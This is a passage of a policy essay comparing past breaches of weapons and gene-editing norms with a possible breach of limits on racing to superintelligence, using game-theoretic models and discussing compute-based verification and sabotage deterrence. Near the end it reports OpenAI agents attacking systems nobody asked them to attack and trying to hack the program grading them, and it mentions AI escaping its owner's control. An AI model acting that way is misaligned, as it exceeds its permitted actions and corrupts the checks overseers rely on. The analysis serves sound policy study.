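During its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. An attack on the town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians. UN investigators had confirmed chemical attacks on Iranians as early as 1984, but Western governments did not want Iran to win. American Legion (2013) notes that the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's use of gas, and adds that violations may become routine if nobody upholds a norm.

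Iraq's chemical attacks became routine. They continued for about five years, and by 1988 they were helping Iraq retake territory. Iraq denied them for most of the war. When its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted them in July 1988, he said that Iran had used gas first. Iran developed its own chemical weapons, but there is little solid evidence that it used them.

Iraq's gas attacks worked and went nearly unpunished, yet hardly any other states began using gas in their own wars. This suggests that success without punishment is not enough to start a cascade. The law also became stricter. More than 140 governments met in Paris in January 1989 to condemn chemical warfare, and four years later the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. It prohibits possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection. Iraq's attacks were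 only part of the reason for the agreement, which the end of the Cold War made much easier to reach.

### Syria and later attacks

The next large chemical attack came 25 years after Halabja. In the spring of 2013 the United States and France accused Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria of using the nerve agent sarin on a small scale against rebels. On August 21 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, a few days after UN investigators arrived in the country. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared chemical weapons.

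Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, a history of the norm against these weapons, thought the attack had strengthened that norm. Price (2013) pointed to the public outcry, Syria's joining the treaty, and both sides' denials that they had used gas, which implicitly conceded that its use was unacceptable.

Reports of chlorine bombs began within months. In 2016, investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, found that Syrian forces had carried out at least three chemical attacks and that the Islamic State had used mustard gas once. Russia rejected the findings and vetoed action in the Security Council. In April 2017, Syrian aircraft used sarin again, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump responded with a cruise missile strike.

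Writing that week in Good Authority (2017), Price was more critical of the response. He thought Assad might have taken the weak reaction in early 2013 as permission for the larger attack in August, and that the vetoes had encouraged him to go on using chlorine. But Price did not expect gas to become routine in future wars, because no one argued that the norm was wrong and he saw no "stampede of would-be violators" waiting to follow Syria. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) examined the nature of the violations, how third parties reacted, whether beliefs and practice still matched the norm, and how well institutions supported it. He again concluded that the overall trend did not indicate erosion.

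His judgment holds up well for other states but badly for Syria. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war by early 2019 and attributed about 98 percent to Assad's forces. Denial preserved the principle, but it also let Assad continue with little penalty, because his allies could always say the facts were in dispute.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) takes the opposite view from Price. It cites violations by Syria, Russia and North Korea and calls enforcement inconsistent and insufficient, though it grants that the treaty has greatly reduced stockpiles. North Korean agents killed their leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in 2017, and Britain blames Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. These were assassination attempts, which suggests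 that some governments will secretly use poisons they would not use openly in war. The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops.

War on the Rocks objects that the major powers react strongly to violations of the norm when the victims are Western but do little for civilians elsewhere. The history fits this fairly well. Ethiopians and Kurds got very little help, while more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury, where the nerve agent killed one British woman. A norm enforced this way could survive in Europe and fail completely for people no great power wanted to defend.

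Institutions have improved since 2013. In 2018 OPCW members created a team with authority to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. SIPRI's *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2019) calls this a step in the right direction, but one that deepened division among the members. Arms Control Association's *Responses to Violations of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons* (2019) reported that gaps in accountability remained. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. It restored them in July 2026, after rebels had overthrown Assad, citing a "significant change in circumstances," according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era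 Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. The 2013 agreement had removed a great deal of Assad's chemical arsenal, but he had kept some of it and continued to use it.

Sudan is now the main test of the ban on chemical weapons. In 2025 the United States accused its government of using them in 2024. African states left Sudan out of their latest line-up for the OPCW's Executive Council, which Matiashe calls a diplomatic setback for the country (*Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, 2026). At the organization's conference in November 2026, Sudan reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty and said that a national committee was checking the allegations (allAfrica, *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2026). The accused government endorses the norm and has so far faced only a mild penalty, the same mixture that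 Price found in Syria.

### Nuclear tests

The norm against nuclear testing is more recent. States carried out more than 2,000 test explosions between 1945 and 1996, when they opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature. The treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, the five established nuclear powers have declared no nuclear explosions since it opened for signature.

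India broke the moratorium on May 11, 1998, and said it had set off five nuclear explosions in three days. It had refused to sign the treaty, which it considered unfair because the established nuclear powers kept their arsenals. President Bill Clinton urged Pakistan not to test and offered aid if it held back, but Pakistan tested on May 28.

The UN Security Council condemned both countries, and the United States and Japan imposed sanctions. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan, and in 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual restrictions. India therefore seems to have gained more than it lost by testing. But no established nuclear power resumed testing because of India's and Pakistan's tests. Both countries declared their own moratoriums soon afterward, and India largely behaved as if it had signed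 the treaty it had openly rejected.

North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council, with China and Russia voting in favor, imposed increasingly severe sanctions, but they failed to stop the program. North Korea acquired weapons that make attacking it very dangerous, which was presumably what it wanted. Again, no other state followed. Most states either had no weapons to test or already had enough data from earlier explosions, so they gave up little by not testing.

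A test by the United States would be harder to contain. On October 30, 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it is the Department of Energy that tests warheads, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, and that later statements by senior officials did not clear up what Trump meant. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. President Putin ordered officials to prepare proposals for a possible Russian test. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) in *Experts* agreed that other nations would test if the United States did, and that testing would help them catch up with American knowledge.

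The testing moratorium was under strain in late 2026, but the United States had evidently not broken it. On September 24 the Russian foreign ministry said Trump's instruction to begin preparing tests was a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT. Six days later the American nuclear weapons agency announced an underground explosion in Nevada that used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China tests in secret by muffling the explosions inside large underground spaces. In October the administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*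 (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (Bolt, 2026), published on November 20, describes a call by Luckey, the founder of a weapons company, to resume nuclear testing.

The phrase "on an equal basis" presents American tests as a reply to what others are already doing. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating can use that suspicion to justify its own breach, whether or not they have cheated. Inspections could help.

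### Gene-edited babies

People have also agreed to limits on technologies other than weapons. Most scientists who worked on editing human embryos had agreed that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with edited embryos until the method was much safer and society had accepted it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV normally needs to enter cells, although established methods could have protected the girls from their father's HIV. Any changes he made could pass to their descendants.

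He did not reject the norm, but claimed to be acting within the spirit of the rules. When he sought ethical approval, he cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which had said such editing might one day be permissible under strict conditions. Almost nobody accepted this defense. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within a day, and the organizers of the Hong Kong conference where He spoke called it irresponsible. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally. The court also convicted two colleagues and mentioned a third edited child.

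Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, came closest to following He Jiankui. In 2019 Rebrikov said that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry said that this would be premature, and he did not go ahead. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials, and it has kept renewing the ban. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody else reported the birth of an edited child.

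The norm then came under pressure from investors. In 2025 several American startups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million and promised to publish its findings and not to attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed that the method was safe. That May, three organizations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. By the start of 2026, none of the startups had announced an attempt at a pregnancy.

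Unlike He Jiankui, these companies want to change the norm before they act. They may also have a better chance of changing it, because waiting for good safety data would remove the most widely shared objection. The norm survived an open breach fairly easily, but it could still give way once the forbidden practice works well and many people want it.

He Jiankui's case also had an advantage that the others lacked, because a court had power over him, and universities, journals and funders had power over anyone who might copy him. No court could imprison the leader of a nuclear state that still controlled its weapons.

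### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who broke the norm | Did it seem to pay? | Who answered, and how | Did the violators deny that the norm was valid? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of cities, 1937–45 | Germany, Italy and Japan, then Britain and the United States | Unclear at the time, mostly no in hindsight | Enemies, in kind | Rarely. They redefined military targets | Collapse during the war, slow recovery after it |
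| Gas, 1915–18 | Germany | No decisive gain | Enemies, in kind | No. Germany relied on a loophole | Collapse during the war, a new ban in 1925 |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China, 1935–45 | Italy and Japan | Yes for Italy, partly for Japan | Weak outside response | Mostly no | Continued use there, almost none in Europe's battles |
| Gas in the Iran–Iraq war | Iraq | Yes | UN criticism, little punishment | Denial until 1988 | Years of use by Iraq, then a stricter treaty |
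| Gas in Syria from 2013 | Syria, and the Islamic State on a smaller scale | Partly | Disarmament deal, two rounds of American-led strikes, Russian vetoes | No. They denied the acts | Hundreds of attacks in Syria, few elsewhere |
| Nuclear tests, 1998 | India, then Pakistan | Yes for India in the long run | Sanctions, mostly short | Yes, India called the treaty unfair | Pakistan followed in 17 days, then both stopped |
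| Nuclear tests, 2006–17 | North Korea | Yes, at a high price | Severe sanctions | Yes | Five more North Korean tests, none by others |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | He Jiankui | No | Prison, stricter laws | No. He claimed to meet the conditions | No known imitation in seven years |

The violator's immediate opponent was the most likely to break the prohibition too. Britain used gas five months after Germany did, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons less than three weeks after India. When the victim could not easily reply in kind, as in Ethiopia, Halabja or Ghouta, the violator was usually the only one to continue. Governments outside the conflict hardly ever treated a breach as permission to do the same in their own wars. This supports the earlier conclusion that a nuclear reply in the same war is more likely than nuclear use by an uninvolved state.

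Success affected whether other states copied a violation less than one might expect. Few states copied Iraq's use of gas even though Iraq gained from it, while city bombing spread among governments that had little evidence it worked. Perhaps few copied Iraq because other governments had no comparable need for gas. Many of them do feel a need for nuclear weapons, so a successful nuclear strike might attract more imitators.

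Norms sometimes survived open denial too. India and North Korea both rejected the test ban, but the moratorium outlasted their tests because the states with the largest arsenals kept to it. The norm against bombing civilians failed even though hardly anyone denied that killing them was wrong, and the strongest states did most of the killing. What the strongest states do after a violation may therefore be a better guide to whether a norm survives than what the violator says, although two examples are limited evidence.

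The table does not give a reliable rate of collapse. Two of its eight cases were collapses, which is compatible with a rate of 10 percent or 50 percent. If one broken norm in ten collapsed, a set of eight would contain two or more collapses about 19 percent of the time. If half collapsed, a set of eight would contain two or fewer about 14 percent of the time. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, but four of them concern gas and two concern nuclear tests, which makes the evidence even weaker.

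The cases are also famous, which biases the selection. People remember norms that failed terribly or that governments later wrote into treaties, but they forget restraints that disappeared without much argument, and they may never hear of breaches that others punished so quickly that nothing came of them. Different examples could make either forecast look stronger. Even the classifications are open to dispute, since Price and the Foreign Policy Research Institute disagree about Syria.

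The largest difference is how much a nuclear war could destroy. After three years of gas warfare, or six years of bombing cities, there were still governments able to write new rules. The world had time to learn from hundreds of chemical attacks in Syria. An exchange of a few hundred nuclear weapons could destroy the countries whose restraint was in question, so even if the norm could eventually recover, it might do so too late. The same danger could also make leaders stop much sooner than they did in 1915 or 1940, and we can't tell from earlier cases which effect would be stronger.

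## After one open violation of a limit on racing to superintelligence

Before anyone broke the prohibitions just compared, governments had signed a treaty or declared a moratorium, or most of the people involved had at least said that the act was wrong. A limit on racing to superintelligence is much less established. Many people have asked for one, and in 2026 several company leaders said they wanted to slow down, but nobody has yet accepted a limit that a violator could break. We therefore have to infer what would follow a breach largely from the nuclear case.

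### A proposal, but not yet a norm

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed by November, according to AI Safety Newsletter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies were not among them.

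Some of those company heads later gave partial support to a slowdown. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI development, which could outrun people's ability to control it. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk of xAI, another competitor, responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

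Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. The executives want a slower race rather than the prohibition that the Statement's signatories want, so a company could keep every promise its leaders have made and still build what the Statement would prohibit.

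The American government has chosen to let AI companies regulate themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It covers how carefully companies build their models but doesn't limit how powerful the models may become.

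Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Schelling's argument about focal points suggests that a limit needs an obvious name and an obvious boundary. The order is therefore awkward for anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence, because the American government now uses that name for software that people use every day.

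China's government has called for international rules on AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. The government has also pressed Chinese industry to adopt AI quickly. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain a crisis after a breach, but it does not commit either government to hold back.

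In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a detailed draft of a stricter agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development. Members would track AI chips, outlaw research that led toward superintelligence, and ban training runs that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The institute acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

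A limit on racing to superintelligence is still only a proposal. Kratochwil and Ruggie suggested testing for a norm by looking at how violators explain themselves and how others respond. Companies pursuing superintelligence do not hide it or apologize for it, and in 2025 Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Something closer to a norm may be forming around safeguards, since six companies have publicly agreed that they owe the public certain precautions. The situation resembles 1946, when many people feared nuclear weapons and governments were discussing international control, but no shared prohibition existed.

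### Promises that already depend on rivals

Some companies have said in advance how a competitor's behavior might change their own. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

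The clause appears to have remained in force well into 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. But on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement about a new model, still linked to the April 2025 version as the current one. OpenAI could adjust much of that version, which requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and even during development for one that reaches the "Critical" level.

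In the threshold model, this is close to an announced threshold of 1. Nuclear states hide or misstate their thresholds, but OpenAI published one, with conditions attached. The duty to acknowledge the change would help preserve a norm, because a company that explains an exception concedes that the rule exists. The duty to stay more protective helps less, because if every developer promised only to be safer than the least careful one, a single careless release could lower everyone's standards to just above that developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

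Anthropic loosened a stronger promise without waiting for anyone to break a rule. In 2023 it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them, but it dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it would still delay development if it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

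Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that the change showed methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing itself.

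Anthropic gave up its commitment in February 2026 because its competitors had never made one. None of them had breached anything. A cascade can therefore start without a dramatic violation, since a company can abandon restraint because it sees that no one else is exercising it.

In November Anthropic moved slightly back toward restraint. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. These steps did not depend on what rivals did.

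They are also small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Under the proposed law, they would total 360 to 540 days, which might be long enough for a government to notice a problem and act.

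### How an AI breach would differ from a nuclear one

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a limit, and one of them, or a company under its protection, openly broke it. The breach would differ from a first nuclear use in ways that affect whether others would break the limit too.

| | Nuclear first use | Breach of a limit on AI | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would others see it? | Almost certainly, and at once | Perhaps not for months, unless the violator announced it | Company disclosures and studies of verification |
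| Would it cause visible horror? | Yes, unless the strike was small or remote | Probably not at first | Inference from the nuclear case |
| Would it leave a lasting lead? | Probably not | Possibly, if it led to superintelligence | A claim by supporters of deterrence, which nobody has tested |
| Could others still punish it? | Yes, though a great power could resist | Yes before it succeeded, perhaps not afterward | Inference from both |
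| Could anyone undo it? | No one could revive the dead, but the fighting could stop | Early on, yes. Later, perhaps not | Inference from the nuclear case |

Secret violations matter too, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating may break the limit openly and call this a response. Trump justified nuclear tests in a similar way, by pointing to what other countries were doing.

Most plans for detecting violations rely on measuring computing power, because large training runs need many expensive chips. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An international limit at 10^26, the number California's 2025 AI safety law uses to define a frontier model, would have missed those models.

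The less hardware a violation needs, the harder it would be to spot. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 such chips 100 days. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal an installation that large. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 2,900 chips over the same period, and these could sit in an ordinary data center among machines doing other work.

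backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A reply there points out that it covers most of the models and not all, so the strongest may have used more. The damage also depends on where the limit is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's threshold of 10^24 is a hundred times lower and would have caught a model trained with slightly under 10^26 operations. But a lower threshold forces inspectors to watch many more data centers, and it would have to keep falling as developers learned to do more with less. If the computing needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years.

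Inspectors could measure the models instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably make a model much more capable during that stage without crossing the limit.

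Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the November model was significantly more capable than the best one Anthropic had released. The public learned this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies.

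People inside the companies could see more. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR, would examine the company's models and monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and report how much of that use goes to making models more capable. They argue that this disclosure alone could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. All these arrangements require the company's cooperation. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept the findings of the other's company auditors as proof of restraint.

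A breach of an AI limit would also look harmless, so it would not cause the fear that Sauer expects to strengthen the nuclear taboo. The first sign might be a press release, or a data center using more electricity than its owner had declared. People do not always need to be horrified to condemn a violation. Scientists condemned He Jiankui for editing the genes of babies who seemed healthy, but most of them already accepted the limit he broke. Without an established norm, governments would have to treat an invisible danger as a crime before it had hurt anyone.

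The third difference is that the violator could gain a larger advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it could not use that monopoly to control the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage. If AI can build better AI, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. The lead might also disappear if a rival stole the model, or matter less than expected because armies and factories take years to build. But governments would act on their fear of a permanent lead, and few would want to wait to find out whether that fear was justified.

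Whether a violation can be punished or reversed depends on timing. A nuclear strike does its harm immediately, whereas months could pass between the start of a forbidden training run and its result. During those months nobody would have died, the violator would have gained little, and it could still stop, so the breach would at first be easier to repair than a nuclear one. If the run succeeded, the superintelligent system might help its owner resist sanctions and attacks. If the system escaped its owner's control, punishment might be useless because no government could stop it.

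The limit would also be harder to restore than nuclear restraint. Even if governments agreed to allow no further violations, the violator would keep a more capable model than anyone else had, whereas a country that had used a nuclear weapon would have no better weapons than before. The other governments would probably demand that the violator delete the model, but they could not easily check that it had kept no copy, and its engineers would still know how to build another.

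### A breach that might win outright

In the repeated game described earlier, others punished every breach, but an AI violator might hope to succeed so completely that nobody could punish it. With the same payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and three periods of punishment, a violator gains 2 immediately and then loses 2 in each of those periods. Discounted to the present, the losses come to 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 4.88, so a punished breach leaves the violator about 2.88 worse off.

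Now suppose that a breach succeeds outright with chance p. The violator then escapes punishment, receives 3 in each later period as usual and collects an extra prize worth 20 today. Together with the immediate gain of 2, success is worth 22. Restraint holds only if the expected gain is smaller than the expected loss:

22p < 2.88(1 − p)

This simplifies to p < 2.88/24.88, or about 0.12. A government that would never break the limit if punishment were certain would break it if it had roughly a one-in-eight chance of success.

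| Extra prize for success | Restraint holds if p is below (three periods of punishment) | Restraint holds if p is below (permanent punishment) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Permanent punishment helps considerably, but it rules out a return to restraint, just as in the original game. It also stops working as the prize grows. If leaders believe that superintelligence would decide who runs the world, almost any chance of success could tempt them to race, and a longer punishment would do little to deter them.

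For a leader who expects success to end in disaster, the prize of 20 becomes a loss of 20. Even if nobody would punish a breach, the leader would gain 2 immediately but lose 20p on average. That loss grows with the chance of success, p, so the leader holds back whenever p is above 0.1.

Most leaders would be unsure. Suppose one thinks a breach has a 50% chance of success, and that success has a chance q of turning into a disaster with a loss of 200, ten times the value of the prize. Without punishment, the breach is worth 2 + 0.5 × [20(1 − q) − 200q], or 12 − 110q, so the leader holds back if q is above about 11%. If the loss from the disaster only equals the value of the prize, q has to be above 60%.

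So a leader who takes the danger seriously might not need outside threats, a moral taboo or trust to hold back. But the people in charge have to believe in the danger, and they may be the least likely to. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small," and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take that position because it is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment of the risk rather than on its rivals.

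Restraint would have to hold for the most optimistic leader as well as the average one. If five governments and companies could each break the limit, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the danger was small, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 41%. Nuclear leaders have rarely been able to make this mistake, because everyone has seen what the weapon does. The prize, losses and probabilities here are invented, and nobody knows the real values.

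### Why others might follow

In the historical cases, when one party broke a limit, its victim or closest rival usually broke it too, while outsiders hardly ever did. This pattern makes a race to superintelligence look more dangerous, because the leading competitors are all already each other's closest rivals. A Chinese breach would threaten both American companies' position and American security, whatever its purpose.

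Another government would compare joining the race with waiting. Suppose the violator has a 30% chance of success if left alone, and the other government would lose 20 if the violator succeeded. By waiting, the other government loses 6 on average. If it joins, each side has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner gains 20 at the loser's expense. Its average loss from joining is therefore zero, which is clearly better than waiting.

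But suppose each side would lose 20 if either succeeded, because neither could control what it had built. Waiting still carries an expected loss of 6, while joining carries one of 8, because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 30% to 40%. The same government with the same rival should then stay out of the race. Whether waiting is the worse choice therefore depends on whether leaders see superintelligence as a weapon or as a danger to whoever builds it.

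In most of their public arguments, people in Washington and at the AI companies now treat superintelligence at least partly as a weapon. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to Basu. If an agreement collapsed, people who already thought this way would have a justification for racing.

Governments might also object that the limit is unfair. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. Countries that are behind could see any limit on further progress as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage, as India saw the test ban. A violator that used this argument would find some sympathy, particularly if the leading country had kept its most capable models in use.

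However, few countries have enough chips and engineers to follow the violator, and one that was a year behind might gain almost nothing by joining the race. A weak nuclear state can still use its weapons after a stronger one has done so, but a government that cannot win the race would have more reason to stop the violator than to copy it.

### Sabotage, sanctions and accidents

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this interest in stopping a rival could keep the peace. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage its projects. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centers. Because each state would expect this, none would make the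 attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers are already in roughly this position, and they recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centers away from cities.

In the extended game, sabotage works by reducing p, the chance that a breach succeeds. If p would otherwise be 30% and the prize is 20, sabotage has to stop at least 61% of the breaches that would have succeeded to bring p below 0.12. This could work even if the saboteurs had no moral objection to superintelligence and wanted to build it themselves. Sabotage is therefore the best reason to think that self-interest could restore a limit after a breach.

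Critics doubt that governments could carry out the proposal. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that it lacked a clear line that would trigger sabotage early enough. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, wrote that year that rivals might fail to see a dangerous project or might attack a harmless one by mistake. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the proposal was comparable to nuclear deterrence and whether a system built on preventive attacks would be stable. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence was still better than the alternatives.

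McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the critics' case. If a frontier model needs less computing power than outsiders assumed, its developer can spread the work over more sites, which saboteurs would have to find and disable. Sabotage might also only delay the violator. A damaged power station might hold up a training run for weeks, but the violator would still have its method and would probably guard the next attempt better.

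Britain and Germany failed to agree on which air raids were punishments, which suggests another danger. A state that bombed a data center might think it was enforcing an agreement, while the state that owned the data center would see an attack on its territory. If both had nuclear weapons, an attempt to restore the limit on AI could lead to nuclear use. Covert sabotage carries less of that risk, but it does less to show other governments that violations fail.

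Sanctions would be safer but slower. Production of the most advanced chips depends on a few companies, above all ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Nuclear violators have seldom depended so heavily on others. Cutting off new chips would not disable those already in place, so sanctions would help most against a violator that still needed years to succeed. They would also work better against China than against the United States, whose allies control much of the supply and might hesitate to punish it. Experience with chemical weapons and India's nuclear tests suggests that governments are often lenient with a friendly or useful violator.

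A frightening accident could make the danger visible in a way that an ordinary breach would not. The closest example so far is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei gives this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

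The incident changed behavior. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security, and Constantin reports that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing the company needed. The White House accord also followed a series of such failures. But nobody stopped racing, and on the day of the accord, according to Basu, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent. Amodei says no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident was a weak test of how much fear can slow the race.

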